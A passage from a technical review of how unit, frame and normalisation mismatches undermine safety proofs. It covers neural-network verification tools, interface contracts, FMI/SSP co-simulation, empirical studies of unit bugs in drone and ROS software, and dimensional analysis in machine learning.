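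This works only if the compiler can solve the equations. Ordinary normalisation is easy because it is linear. But if the car's software also changed every reading above 4 m to 4 m, a network input of 1 could come from many different readings. A compiler that can solve only linear equations would then have no formula for recovering the original reading.

Vehicle also converts counterexamples back to physical units, so network inputs of 0.9 and 0.5 become readings of 3.2 m and 0 m, which an engineer can judge. It uses the same specification to generate a penalty for the training program to minimise, so the network is trained for the same property it is verified against. The team has proved both translations sound in Agda, but has not formalised the correctness of the export that links the result to a proof about the whole car.

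The remaining risk is that the specification's copy of the normalisation formula may stop matching the car's. Suppose the team retrains the network with (x + 5)/10 and forgets to update the specification. A network input of 0.90625 then means 3.25 m in the proof but 4.06 m in the car. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the old proof stops working after retraining. But a new proof with the old formula would be about the wrong positions, and the fingerprint does not cover the car's conversion code.

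Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey wrote that other specification languages could not, in general, include normalisation. CAISAR's results show that it is possible at least for ACAS Xu. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey also object to the common practice of merging several networks into one file, because users then verify a different file from the one they deploy. The same objection applies to adding normalisation to a network, unless the team also deploys the new file. If it does, there is only one copy of the normalisation constants, which prevents a mismatch between copies.

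The team must then remove the old conversion from the car's software. Otherwise, every reading will be normalised twice. The software will convert positions from −4 m to 4 m into numbers from 0 to 1, which the network will treat as positions from 0 to 1 m. The network would steer as if the car were always near the centre, even at the edge of the road, even though the proof about the file would still be correct.

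A team could also attach metadata to the network file that gives the name, unit, mean and range of each input. This would not change the network or the solver's work. VNN-LIB 2.0 does not require such metadata, so somebody would have to write a tool to compare it with the specification. It could also go out of date after retraining, unless the training program writes it. It would probably be most useful if a compiler like Vehicle's read the constants from it, so that nobody had to copy them by hand.

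For simple rescaling, changing the first layer's weights and deploying the modified network seems the safest of these options, because it leaves the least to keep consistent. Compiling is better if the network file cannot change or if the conversion is too complicated to put into the weights.

Neither Vehicle nor CAISAR checks the unit of the raw number. The car's readings in Vehicle are plain rational numbers, and CAISAR's distance of 55,947.691 is not labelled as feet. If the car's sensor reported feet, both tools would accept a specification in metres. The published Vehicle specification declares the network's first input as "currentPosition" but later refers to it as "currentSensor". A compiler should reject the undeclared name, but it could not distinguish a true position from a sensor reading, which can differ by 0.25 m, because both have the same type.

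A team can find many of these faults by passing a few recorded raw measurements through both the deployed software and the specification's conversion, then comparing the numbers that reach the network's first layer. If the raw values all differ from one another, the comparison will reveal a wrong constant, a swapped position or a second normalisation.

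## Interface contracts and coupled simulation models

A conversion is correct only if somebody knows what the numbers mean on both sides. The Mars Climate Orbiter project had written these meanings down in an interface document, but nobody checked the software against it. An interface contract records, in a form that people or tools can check, what each side of an interface assumes and guarantees about the variables they share.

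### Assume-guarantee contracts

Formally, a contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of behaviours required of a component's surroundings, and the guarantee G is the set of behaviours required of the component. A component M satisfies the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, explain that contracts let a manufacturer subcontract parts of a system and still be sure that the parts will fit together. A component can have several contracts, and *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) represents each component by a set of contracts that cover both functional and non-functional aspects.

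A supplier rarely offers exactly the contract that the manufacturer wrote, so the two need a rule for when one contract can replace another. The supplier's contract (A′, G′) refines the manufacturer's contract (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and A ∩ G′ ⊆ G

The supplier's part must work in every situation the manufacturer's contract allows, and in those situations it must promise at least as much.

Suppose the manufacturer of a robot arm needs a brake that works at speeds up to 2 m/s and stops the arm within 500 mm. Its contract assumes v ≤ 2 and guarantees s ≤ 500. A supplier who works in kilometres per hour and centimetres offers a brake whose contract assumes v ≤ 5 and guarantees s ≤ 80. A tool that compares only the numbers will confirm the refinement, because every v up to 2 is also at most 5 and every s up to 80 is also at most 500. But the brake is guaranteed only up to 1.39 m/s, and it may need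 as much as 800 mm to stop the arm.

Refinement compares sets of numbers, and in this example both comparisons are wrong. The supplier uses a smaller speed unit than the manufacturer, which makes the assumption look more generous than it is, and a larger length unit, which makes the guarantee look stricter than it is. For upper limits, a mismatch is therefore dangerous when the supplier's unit is smaller in an assumption or larger in a guarantee.

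The guarantee applies only when its assumption holds, so the team must also prove that the arm never moves too fast for the brake. That proof succeeds too, because v never exceeds 2 in the arm's model and the brake's contract allows up to 5.

### An entry for each shared variable

The brake's contract needed units, but a unit is only one of the things that two teams can interpret differently. The table shows what an entry for the robot arm's speed might contain on each side:

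| Field | Specification | World model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Gripper | Gripper | Same |
| Kind of quantity | Speed | Speed | Same |
| Unit | mm/s | m/s | Convert 250 to 0.25 |
| Reference frame | Factory floor | Robot's base | Same only if the base stands still |
| Sign | Never negative | Never negative | Same |
| Time base | Every instant | A sample every 10 ms | Add a safety margin |
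| Normalisation | None | None | Same |
| Valid range | 0 to 2,000 | 0 to 2 | Same after conversion |

A team can compare the entries in this order:

1. **Match the symbols.** Each symbol in the specification needs exactly one counterpart in the model, and a person should confirm that both describe the same object. If v were the gripper's speed on one side and the speed of a point halfway along a straight, rotating arm on the other, the numbers would differ by a factor of two and every other field could still agree.
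2. **Compare kinds, then units.** Different units of one kind need a conversion. Different kinds need a person to work out what information is missing.
3. **Compare frames, signs and clocks.** If the gripper's speed can change by at most 5 m/s² and the model has a sample every 10 ms, the margin for a completed record is 5 × 0.01/2 = 0.025 m/s. The samples must then stay at or below 0.225 m/s.
4. **Undo any normalisation**, so that both sides are in physical units.
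5. **Compare ranges.** This can also reveal a sign mismatch. If the model stored a signed velocity, its range would be −2 to 2, and v ≤ 0.25 would put no limit on backward motion.
6. **Test for vacuous proofs.**

An empty field should count as a mismatch. If it counts as agreement, the variables that nobody documented will pass most easily.

### Comparing ranges without labels

The fifth step can work even if nobody recorded a unit. In the original robot arm example, the specification has a limit of 250 and the model has a range of 0 to 2. A limit outside its variable's range is either always satisfied or never satisfied, so a tool that compares the limit with the range will flag this one.

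The check takes little effort but is coarse. The intended limit is 0.25 m/s and the model's maximum is 2 m/s, so the check misses any mismatch that loosens the limit by a factor of up to 8, including one as large as the orbiter's 4.45. In general, it detects a loosened maximum only if the error factor is larger than the ratio of the variable's own maximum to the intended limit. It works best for limits close to the limits of the machine's capability, and it finds nothing if the modeller left the variable's range unbounded.

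### Vacuity detection

Model checkers have a more general way to detect rules that hold for an uninteresting reason. After a proof succeeds, the tool replaces one part of the rule with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to satisfy. If the rule still holds, the proof did not depend on that part, and the tool reports the proof as vacuous.

The robot arm's rule is "always, if a person is near, then v ≤ 250". It has two parts to test:

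- Replacing "v ≤ 250" with "false" gives "nobody is ever near". This fails in a model where people can approach the arm, so the test finds nothing wrong.
- Replacing "a person is near" with "true" gives "v is always at most 250". This still holds, so the tool reports that the condition about people is irrelevant.

An engineer who reads the second report will probably ask why a rule about people doesn't depend on people, and so find the wrong unit. Some simpler tools would miss the error because they check only whether the condition can ever arise, and people do come near the arm.

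The method also fails if the rule has no condition. For "v is always at most 250", the only replacement gives "always false", which no model satisfies, so the tool reports nothing. The method treats "v ≤ 250" as a single statement and does not check whether 250 is a sensible number.

A report of vacuity can also be a false alarm. A cautious controller that never exceeds 0.2 m/s, with or without people nearby, satisfies the correct rule and makes the condition about people irrelevant. To distinguish the cases, the team can replace the controller with one that may send any command. The correct rule then fails because the arm can reach 2 m/s, while the faulty rule still holds, which shows that its proof depended only on the motors.

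Neither test finds an error that leaves the rule with some effect. The team can look for such errors by lowering the limit until the proof fails. If the controller slows the arm to 0.2 m/s near people, the proof starts to fail when the limit drops below 0.2 m/s. The correct limit of 0.25 m/s is 25% above that speed. If an error had multiplied the limit by 4.45, to 1.11 m/s, it would be more than five times that speed. Such a large gap doesn't prove there is an error, but an engineer who expected a tight limit would have a reason to look for one.

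### Units in the Functional Mock-up Interface

Engineers who connect simulation models have to compare shared variables at every connection. The main standard for this work is the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI). More than 280 tools support it, according to the Modelica Association's *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models*. prostep ivip's *Fact Sheet* dates the release of version 3.0 to 10 May 2022. A model in this format is called a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), a ZIP file that contains the model's code and an XML file describing its variables. The tool that loads and runs an FMU is called the importer.

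The units are in the XML file. While the simulation runs, the importer and the FMU exchange plain numbers. The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* provides for most of a contract entry, with some gaps:

| Part of the entry | Place in FMI 3.0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of quantity | `quantity` | The names have no standard |
| Unit | `unit` | Optional |
| Reference frame and sign | Free text in `description` | Only people can compare it |
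| Time base | Unit of the independent variable | Seconds if nobody defines it |
| Normalisation | Factor and offset of a unit | Linear rescaling only |
| Valid range | `min` and `max` | The whole range of the number format if missing |

A unit's name can be any text. Its meaning comes from the exponents of the seven SI base units and the radian, plus a factor and an offset. A value v converts to base units by the formula

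v_base = factor × v + offset

A bar has the exponents of a pascal and a factor of 100,000. A degree Fahrenheit has a factor of 5/9 and an offset of 255.37, so 68 °F becomes 293.15 K. A factor and an offset could also describe a neural network's normalised input. If a network receives a = (x + 4)/8 for a position x in metres, the author could define a unit of length with a factor of 8 and an offset of −4, and an importer that converts units would then undo the normalisation.

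For a temperature rise, the author has to set the `relativeQuantity` flag so that the importer ignores the offset. Two connected variables should have the same setting, so comparing them catches the error if only one author forgot the flag. If both forgot it, the settings match, and the importer converts the rise as if it were an absolute temperature.

FMI defines the hertz as 2π radians per second. An importer that converts units will therefore turn 50 Hz into 314 radians per second, which is right for a rotating shaft but meaningless for a sensor's sampling rate. The Modelica Association concedes that base units cannot distinguish energy from torque or frequency from angular velocity, and that solving this would require standard names for quantities.

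A variable can also have a display unit for menus and plots. An engine's speed may be in radians per second inside the FMU and in revolutions per minute on the screen. If an engineer reads a safe maximum of 3,000 off the plot and writes ω ≤ 3000 for the underlying variable, the rule will allow speeds up to about 28,600 revolutions per minute.

#### Which checks are compulsory

The standard requires variables to refer only to units defined in their file, and the numbers exchanged to be in the stated unit. An importer can check the first requirement. For example, OpenModelica's *OMC FMU log* contains an error from the Python importer FMPy, which stopped because a variable's unit had no definition. An importer can't test the second requirement from the file, so meeting it depends on the FMU's author.

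Checks between connected variables are optional, and a tool may ignore unit definitions completely. If both variables define base units, the suggested rule is that their exponents must be identical. If only the factors or offsets differ, the importer either converts the value or reports an error. In the 2022 edition, the Modelica Association prints the whole passage, including the word "must", in the square brackets that mark non-normative text.

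If only one side of a connection defines a base unit, the suggested rule is to copy the number unchanged. A dimensionless unit is still defined, with every exponent equal to zero, so an importer could reject a connection between a dimensionless number and a pressure. It would accept a connection between a pressure and a variable without a unit.

#### A connection that passes the data-type check

Suppose a pump model calculates pressure in bars and a safety monitor expects pascals. The monitor raises an alarm above 600,000 Pa, or 6 bar. Both variables are 64-bit floating-point numbers, so the data types match. The pump then reaches 8 bar:

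| Unit declared by the pump | Unit declared by the monitor | What the importer does | Number the monitor receives | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bar | Pa | Converts | 800,000 | Yes |
| bar | Pa | Ignores units | 8 | No |
| None | Pa | Copies | 8 | No |
| Pa, by mistake | Pa | Copies | 8 | No |

The monitor serves as a specification here, so the simulation reports that the pump satisfies a pressure limit it has exceeded by a third. A strict importer that rejected missing units would catch the third case. The fourth case resembles the orbiter's file. A range check would help if the monitor's author had declared a minimum of, say, 90,000 Pa, a little below normal air pressure, because 8 is far below that minimum.

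### Values between communication steps

In the car industry, FMI most commonly connects models through co-simulation, in which each FMU has its own solver. The importer sets an FMU's inputs, calls `fmi3DoStep` to advance it by some interval, and then reads its outputs, as *Integrating SystemC TLM into FMI 3.0 Co-Simulations with an Open-Source Approach* (2025) describes. The models exchange values only at the ends of these intervals, called communication steps.

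Between exchanges, an FMU still needs a value for each input, and the simplest method is to hold the last one received. Suppose one FMU models a robot arm and another checks that the arm stays at least 0.5 m from a person. If the arm approaches at 2 m/s and the models exchange values every 0.1 s, the held distance can be up to 0.2 m too large, so the checking model may still use 0.5 m when the true distance is 0.3 m.

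Another method is to extrapolate, using the rate at which the distance was changing at the last exchange. If that rate changes by at most 5 m/s², the error over the step is at most ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.025 m, an eighth of the error from holding. But extrapolation relies on smooth motion. If a person who was standing still suddenly steps towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the extrapolated distance will be up to 0.16 m too large.

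FMI 2.0 had a function that gave an FMU the rates of change of its inputs. Version 3.0 removed it and lets the importer update inputs during a step instead. The importer can do this only for variables whose author has enabled such updates, which are off by default.

A variable can also have more than one value at a single moment. FMI numbers the events that occur at the same instant, so if a valve opens at 2.1 s, the state before it opens has the time (2.1, 0) and the state after it opens has the time (2.1, 1). If the pressure falls from 7 bar to 5 bar then, a recording that keeps one value per time stamp may contain only the 5 bar value. If no other sample was taken while the pressure was above 6 bar, a rule that limits pressure to 6 bar would pass even though the pressure had exceeded the limit.

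### What SSP adds

FMI describes individual models. The Modelica Association's companion *System Structure and Parameterization Standard* (2024), or SSP, describes how to connect them and which parameters to give them, using the same unit definitions as FMI. A system designer can also use an SSP file as a template that lists a component's inputs, outputs and units before anybody has built it. The supplier then writes a model to fit the template. The file thus serves as a simple interface contract, without assumptions or guarantees about behaviour.

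Importers may convert units automatically on each connection, unless the author sets `suppressUnitConversion` to true. The author can also add a linear transformation, target = factor × source + offset. The importer applies this transformation after any automatic conversion, or instead of it if conversion is suppressed.

Automatic unit conversion creates a risk of converting twice. Suppose a pump calculates in pascals, a monitor works in bars with a limit of 6, and neither file declares a unit. An engineer adds a factor of 0.00001 to the connection, so 800,000 Pa correctly arrives as 8 bar. Later, both suppliers declare units in their files. The importer now converts 800,000 Pa to 8 bar and then applies the engineer's factor, so the monitor receives 0.00008 and raises no alarm, although the pressure is over the limit. To prevent this, an author who enters a conversion factor by hand should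 suppress automatic conversion on that connection.

SSP can also translate true-or-false signals. Suppose an emergency button sends "true" when somebody presses it, and a motor's input must be "true" for the motor to run. The connection has to swap the two values. SSP allows incomplete translation tables and leaves any value without an entry unchanged. If an engineer enters only "false becomes true", the motor receives "true" whether or not anybody presses the button.

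SSP also leaves it to each tool to handle models with different time units. An FMU's time is in seconds unless its author defines another unit. If one model uses seconds, another uses milliseconds, and a tool advances both by 0.1, the second advances only a thousandth as far as the first. SSP doesn't specify the size of the communication step either, because that depends on the simulation algorithm. Two tools can therefore run the same SSP file and calculate different distances between the arm and the person.

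### Semantic adaptation between simulators

Models can differ in how they represent change. A room model produces a temperature that varies continuously, while a thermostat controller may respond only to events such as "too hot". Such gaps can also arise between a model and FMI, and attempts to close them have led to various proposed adaptations of FMI, according to *On a federated architecture for utilizing domain-specific descriptive models* (2022).

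Engineers usually connect mismatched models with a wrapper, a layer of code that translates one model's behaviour into the form another expects. This is called semantic adaptation. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) found that no wrapper is best for all cases, because the right one depends on the models and the simulation's purpose. Even the format of events can differ, since one model may expect all events as text in a single signal while another has a separate signal for each. The methods the survey covers need someone who knows the field to describe the adaptation.

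In the survey's thermostat example, the wrapper around one model decides when to turn off the radiator. That decision belongs in the controller and, according to the survey, should move there as the design matures. Until then, a proof about the controller can be misleading. Suppose a specification requires the radiator to turn off within 10 seconds of every "too hot" event, and its author takes "too hot" to mean above 22 °C. If the wrapper sends the event only at 25 °C, the controller can satisfy the requirement while the room stays at 24 °C all day. The event has no unit, and the threshold that defines it appears in neither the specification nor the controller. The contract entry for an event should therefore state its trigger condition.

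*Automatic integration of SystemC in the FMI standard for Software-defined Vehicle design* (2025) automates parts of the wrapping for models in SystemC, a C++ library for simulating digital hardware. This can save engineers from writing the function calls and matching the data types by hand, but someone still has to specify what temperature counts as "too hot".

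## How common these errors are and what checkers find

Open-source software for drones and robots gives some idea of how often engineers mix up units and reference frames, because researchers can read both the code and the record of its repairs. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that unit errors account for over 10% of the bugs in drone firmware, the software that flies the aircraft, and that over 30% of these errors cause crashes. However, the first figure is smaller in the study the paper cites, and the second doesn't appear there.

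### Bugs in drone firmware

*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, 2021) covers 277 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used firmware projects. About two thirds of them (183) are "semantic" bugs, in which the code runs normally but does the wrong thing. Incorrect unit conversions contribute to over 10% of the semantic bugs. As a share of all 277 bugs, the figure is 6.5%, or about 18 bugs, including mistakes in converting orientations.

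The bug study gives no crash rate for unit errors. It attributes 18 crashes to semantic bugs as a whole, so a rate above 30% would mean that unit errors caused about six of them. This is possible, and the two researchers who worked on both papers may have used unpublished details, but the published tables cannot confirm it.

The sample could not include unit errors that nobody noticed, because the team drew it from more than 22,000 reported issues. They kept those that developers had labelled as bugs and closed with an accepted repair between 2016 and 2020. Removing duplicates and bugs outside the firmware left 277 bugs.

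In one bug from the study, a message gave an altitude above sea level, but ArduPilot's navigation code read it as a height above the launch point. If the launch site were 80 m above sea level, a command to fly at 200 m above sea level would send the drone 200 m above the launch site instead of 120 m.

Both projects exchange such messages with the pilot's computer in a protocol called MAVLink. Mistakes are easy to make because MAVLink has 21 types of coordinate frame and no standard unit for each quantity. The SA4U paper counts over 450 message fields with distances in metres and 35 with distances in centimetres. Times are in microseconds in over 100 fields and in milliseconds in 60 others.

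### Metres subtracted from centimetres

An ArduPilot function that predicts the vertical gap between a drone and an obstacle subtracts metres from centimetres. It multiplies the closing speed in metres per second by the time in seconds, subtracts the product from the current gap in centimetres, and divides the result by 100 to get metres.

Suppose the gap is 20 m and shrinks by 4 m/s. After 5 seconds it is zero, and the drone hits the obstacle. The function calculates 2,000 − 4 × 5 = 1,980 and returns 19.8 m, so the drone does not turn away. A checker that records only dimensions accepts the code, because the code subtracts a length from a length.

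### How SA4U finds unit errors

Somebody had already reported the ArduPilot bug, but Taylor and colleagues use it to explain their checker, SA4U, which looks for such errors without asking programmers for labels. It works as follows:

1. It reads the units and frames of message fields from MAVLink's definition files.
2. It runs the firmware in a simulator and compares the program's variables with physical quantities whose units it knows. A variable gets a quantity's unit if the two are always nearly equal. If one is a constant multiple of the other, SA4U scales the unit to match. It also matches a variable to a quantity that eventually reaches the variable's value, which identifies a target altitude because the drone ends up there.
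3. It stores each unit as a list of exponents and the base-10 logarithm of its scale, so a centimetre is a metre with scale −2. Multiplying two units then adds their scales, which keeps the equations linear.
4. It turns the source code into equations between units and frames, and reports an error if a solver finds that they have no solution.

In the ArduPilot function, the gap has scale −2 and the speed multiplied by time has scale 0, so the subtraction fails the check.

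SA4U found five of six known bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, and 14 that nobody had reported. Twelve of the 14 involve reference frames, according to the paper's table (its text gives 13). Only two mix units of the same dimension. In one of these, a GPS driver failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds.

Another of the 14 concerns a time stamp that counts microseconds either from when the system started or from 1 January 1970. The receiver has to use the size of the number to tell which, and ArduPilot's code mixed the two. The developers confirmed the bug but had not decided how to fix it when the paper appeared.

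SA4U also raises many false alarms. In five randomly chosen files it made 32 reports, of which 20 were true, counting duplicates. One cause is coincidence in the simulation, which can make SA4U label an altitude in metres as centimetres. The number of labels also depends heavily on the confidence required for an "eventually reaches" match. Lowering it from 97.5% to 95% increased the number of matches from 8,613 to 19,841.

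### Checkers for robot code

Older checkers target ROS, whose standard messages have fields with known units. Phriky-Units, from 2017, follows these units through a program's arithmetic and reports sums, comparisons and assignments whose units don't match. In a test on 213 open-source systems with over 900,000 lines of code, it found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems, and 87% of its high-confidence reports were correct.

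Phriky-Units can't assign units to most variables that don't come from a standard message. In *Phys* (2018), Kate, Ore and colleagues added less certain hints, such as variable names. Their tool, Phys, gives a weight of 0.7 to a name that suggests a speed, and 0.95 to an assignment from a variable with a known unit. It combines the hints to pick the most probable unit for each variable.

In a wheeled robot's control code, Phys found a subtraction that mixed a wheel's rotation speed with a speed in metres per second. If the wheel's radius were 0.1 m, driving at 1 m/s would require the wheel to turn at 10 radians per second, but a controller that used the 1 directly would command only 1 radian per second. Kate and colleagues note that engineers often blame the low-level controller for such a fault and make it more sensitive to compensate, which can make the robot unstable. The unit error then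 stays in the code and never appears in a bug report.

The two tools and SA4U had these results on files that researchers checked by hand:

| Tool | Sample | Reports | True | Distinguishes metres from centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-Units | 30 random ROS files | 43 | 43 (100%) | No |
| Phys | The same 30 files | 56 | 54 (96%) | No |
| Phriky-Units | 60 ROS files that Phys had flagged | 78 | 75 (96%) | No |
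| Phys | The same 60 files | 190 | 156 (82%) | No |
| SA4U | 5 random firmware files | 32 | 20 (about 62%) | Yes |

The percentages can't be used to rank the tools, because SA4U looks for more kinds of error, and in different software. "True" means the researchers judged the units inconsistent, but inconsistent units don't always make a robot misbehave. Many of Phys's false alarms came from variables that programmers had deliberately used for both linear and angular speed.

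The 60 flagged files came from a run in which Phys analysed 28,484 ROS files from GitHub and reported inconsistencies in 990 of them (3.5%). Of the 60, 45 had at least one true report. If the same proportion held for all 990, about 740 files, or 2.6% of the total, would contain a real inconsistency that Phys can detect. This is a rough lower limit for such code, since Phys treats a centimetre as a metre and ignores frames.

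### Interaction bugs in newer robot software

Mismatches still occur in actively maintained projects. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, collected 364 bugs from ten ROS projects that arose where two components, or a component and its surroundings, interact. They analysed a random third of them, 121 bugs. Several are interpretation mismatches:

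- A steering controller treated its command as a velocity, although its documentation described a position. A command of 0.3 should turn the wheels to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, and hold them there. As a velocity, it would turn them by another 17 degrees every second.
- A program that estimates a robot's motion from its wheels reported the turning speed with the wrong sign, so a left turn looked like a right turn.
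- A component compared two time stamps in different formats and crashed.

The crash was the easiest of these to notice. Even a dimension check could have caught the steering bug, since radians and radians per second have different exponents of time, but only if both sides of the interface had declared their units. The check would have missed the reversed sign, because changing a sign doesn't change the dimensions.

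The study does not measure how common unit errors are, because its classification has no category for them. The closest category, "interface misuse", contains 17 bugs (14%) but also covers problems such as empty fields. Chen and colleagues searched for candidates with words such as "topic", "callback" and "hardware", so they may have missed unit errors described in other terms.

Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, analysed 228 questions from a ROS help forum about failed attempts to configure a robot. They sorted the problems into 50 sub-categories and found no existing detection technique for 27 of them. They stopped adding questions once no new categories appeared, so the sample is good for listing the kinds of error but not for measuring their frequency.

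Canelas and colleagues trace these problems to assumptions that ROS neither enforces nor documents. For example, a navigation component may need to know that the camera is 10 cm above the wheels. The forum and the record of repairs include only problems that somebody noticed.

### Why programmers rarely use unit libraries

A unit library would let the compiler reject the subtraction in ArduPilot, yet Taylor and colleagues report that popular open-source drone firmware uses none. One reason they give is that programmers would have to label every variable, which is a lot of work in a project with more than 800,000 lines. Another is that some libraries slow the program down, while others check only certain expressions. The SA4U paper cites 2021 research by McKeever and others as evidence that labelling remains a main obstacle. Kate and colleagues add the effort of modifying existing systems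 and changing habits.

*Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (Ore, Elbaum and colleagues, 2018) counts type checking among the most successful ways to ensure that programs have desirable properties. But the labels have to be right. In a later experiment, 97 developers chose physical units for variables in 20 pieces of unfamiliar robot code. They picked the correct unit only 51% of the time, and each correct label took about two minutes. A single suggested unit greatly improved their accuracy if it was right and greatly reduced it if it was wrong.

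At two minutes per label, labelling 36 variables shared by a specification and a model would take 72 minutes, so time is a weak reason to skip it in a safety proof. Accuracy is a bigger concern, because about half the labels would be wrong if an outsider added them afterwards and did no better than the developers in the experiment. The people who write the specification and the model should therefore label their own variables as they write them.

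Tools that infer labels can reduce the work but introduce errors. Phys's first choice was right for 89% of the variables to which Phriky-Units could assign no unit. That is much more accurate than the developers were without help, but the experiment suggests that a reviewer who sees only the first choice will often accept it when it is wrong.

### Estimating what the checkers miss

A checker's precision is the share of its reports that are true, and its recall is the share of real errors that it reports. All the percentages in the table are precision. A checker with 54 true reports would have the same precision whether it had missed six errors (90% recall) or 486 (10% recall). Neither the SA4U paper nor the Phys paper gives an overall recall, because nobody knows how many errors the code contains. SA4U detected five of six known bugs, but this is a very small sample and includes only errors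 that somebody had already found.

In principle, two checkers could be used to estimate the total number of errors, much as biologists use two catches to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists mark and release 100 fish, then make a second catch later. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500.

Capture-recapture, the method used to estimate fish populations, does not give useful estimates of the total number of errors with the existing tools. In the 60 flagged files, Phys found everything that Phriky-Units found, so the estimated total would be just Phys's 156 true reports. But the method assumes that the two tools find errors independently, while Phys reuses the table of message units from Phriky-Units, and the researchers chose the files because Phys had flagged them. In the drone firmware,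 Phys found none of SA4U's 14 new bugs, and with no overlap the method gives no finite estimate.

Errors that survive testing also differ from those that testing removes. Most of the new bugs SA4U found span several procedures. Taylor and colleagues think this is because even simple manual tests expose a unit error within one function, whereas programmers easily misunderstand what another function requires. Similar misunderstandings can arise between a specification and its model if different people write them. However, all these studies examined program code, so their rates don't apply to specifications or world models.

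A team can still measure how well its own checks work by planting errors, an approach that Kate and colleagues planned to try with Phys. The team could copy the specification, change metres to millimetres in one rule, reverse an axis in another, replace seconds with steps in a third, and count how many of the changes its checks detect. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the checks probably detect a larger share of them. But if the checks miss a planted error, they would also miss a real one of the same kind.

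## Dimensional analysis in learning models from data

Engineers can use a learning program to fit a world model to measurements instead of writing it by hand. The fitted function may contain thousands of numbers that nobody can label with units, so the checkers described so far have little to examine. But if the function describes a physical law, it must work in any system of units, which rules out many functions before the program has seen any data.

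### The Pi theorem

The requirement leads to Buckingham's Pi theorem of 1914. If a law relates n quantities that have r independent dimensions between them, the theorem lets engineers rewrite it as a relation between n − r dimensionless groups. A dimensionless group is a product of powers of quantities in which all the units cancel, such as the ratio of two lengths.

The proof uses the freedom to choose units. Suppose a law gives a positive quantity a as f(a₁, …, a_k, b₁, …, b_m), where a₁ to a_k have independent dimensions and every other quantity's dimension is a product of powers of theirs. Because the law holds in every system of units, it holds in the one where a₁ to a_k all equal 1. In those units, the number for each remaining quantity is a dimensionless group, namely the quantity divided by the matching product of powers of a₁ to a_k. With Π for these groups, the law becomes

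Π = f(1, …, 1, Π₁, …, Π_m)

and k of the inputs have disappeared.

For example, the period T of a pendulum might depend on its length l, the acceleration of gravity g and the mass m of the bob. These are four quantities in three dimensions, so there is one group. The product Tᵃlᵇgᶜmᵈ is dimensionless if three exponents are zero:

- time: a − 2c = 0
- length: b + c = 0
- mass: d = 0

Setting c = 1 gives a = 2 and b = −1, so the group is T²g/l. The mass drops out because no other quantity has kilograms in its units to cancel it. Since this is the only group, it must equal a constant, so T is proportional to √(l/g). The constant, which is 4π² for small swings, has to come from an experiment or from the equations of motion. If a 1 m pendulum has a period of 2.0 s, a 4 m pendulum will have a period of 4.0 s, and the 1 m pendulum would have a period of 4.9 s on the Moon.

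Wide swings add a fifth quantity, the starting angle, which is already dimensionless. The constant then becomes an unknown function of the angle, and a pendulum released at 90 degrees takes about 18% longer per swing than one with a small swing. A learning program has to find only that function, so if it needed ten values of each input, it would need 10 experiments instead of 10,000. In general, according to Botta and Jansson, the number of samples falls from Nᵏ⁺ᵐ to Nᵐ, where N is the number of values per input.

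### A typed version

Botta and Jansson stated the theorem in Idris, a programming language with dependent types, but could not turn the textbook proof into a program. That proof assumes that the output's dimension is independent of the inputs' dimensions and derives a contradiction, without calculating the exponents that connect them.

They therefore wrote a function, `applyPi`, for which the user supplies three things:

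- evidence that some of the inputs have independent dimensions
- exponents that express the dimensions of the output and the other inputs in terms of those inputs
- any function from real numbers to a real number, which may come from machine learning

`applyPi` forms the groups, passes them to the user-supplied function and multiplies the result by a product of powers that restores the dimension. Botta and Jansson proved that the resulting function respects changes of units for any function the user supplies.

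For the pendulum, the user lists mass, length and acceleration with the exponents 0, 1 and −1. These give the square of the period, because the library allows only whole-number exponents. The supplied function has no inputs left, so it is just the constant 4π². If the user forgets g, no product of powers of a mass and a length gives a time, so no valid exponents exist and the compiler rejects the program. The compiler still accepts a wrong constant. With 2π instead of 4π², every predicted period would be too short by a factor of 2.5.

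### Feeding groups to the learner

Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, gave an algorithm that works with most learning methods:

1. Write each input's unit as a list of whole-number exponents.
2. Solve linear equations in whole numbers to find the products of inputs whose exponents are all zero.
3. Train the learner on those products instead of the raw inputs.
4. Multiply its output by a product of inputs that has the right unit.

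They tried this on a simulation of vegetation in dry land, to predict the average plant density after 200 days. The simulation has 16 parameters and four base units (litre, gram, day and metre), so there are 12 groups. Although a litre is a thousandth of a cubic metre, they treated litres and metres as separate dimensions because the simulation never converts volumes of water into distances. This removed one more group.

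They trained two linear regressions on 1,000 simulations and tested them on 100 others. The regression on raw parameters had a mean squared error of 26.3, and the one on groups had 12.6, or typical errors of 5.1 and 3.5 grams per square metre. Both regressions left out the simulations in which all the plants died.

The theorem doesn't determine which groups to use. If A and B are groups, AB and A/B are groups too, and one pair may be much easier to learn from than another. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (2022) uses data to choose the groups. One of its three methods, BuckiNet, is a neural network whose first layer learns to combine the inputs into a smaller number of groups. Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Dimensionless learning based on information*, instead rank the groups by how much information they share with the output.

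### Searching only consistent formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) describes a program, Φ-SO, that builds each formula symbol by symbol and tracks the units the next symbol needs. If a formula for a speed begins "v₀ +", the rest of the sum must also be a speed, so the program can propose acceleration times time but not acceleration times time squared.

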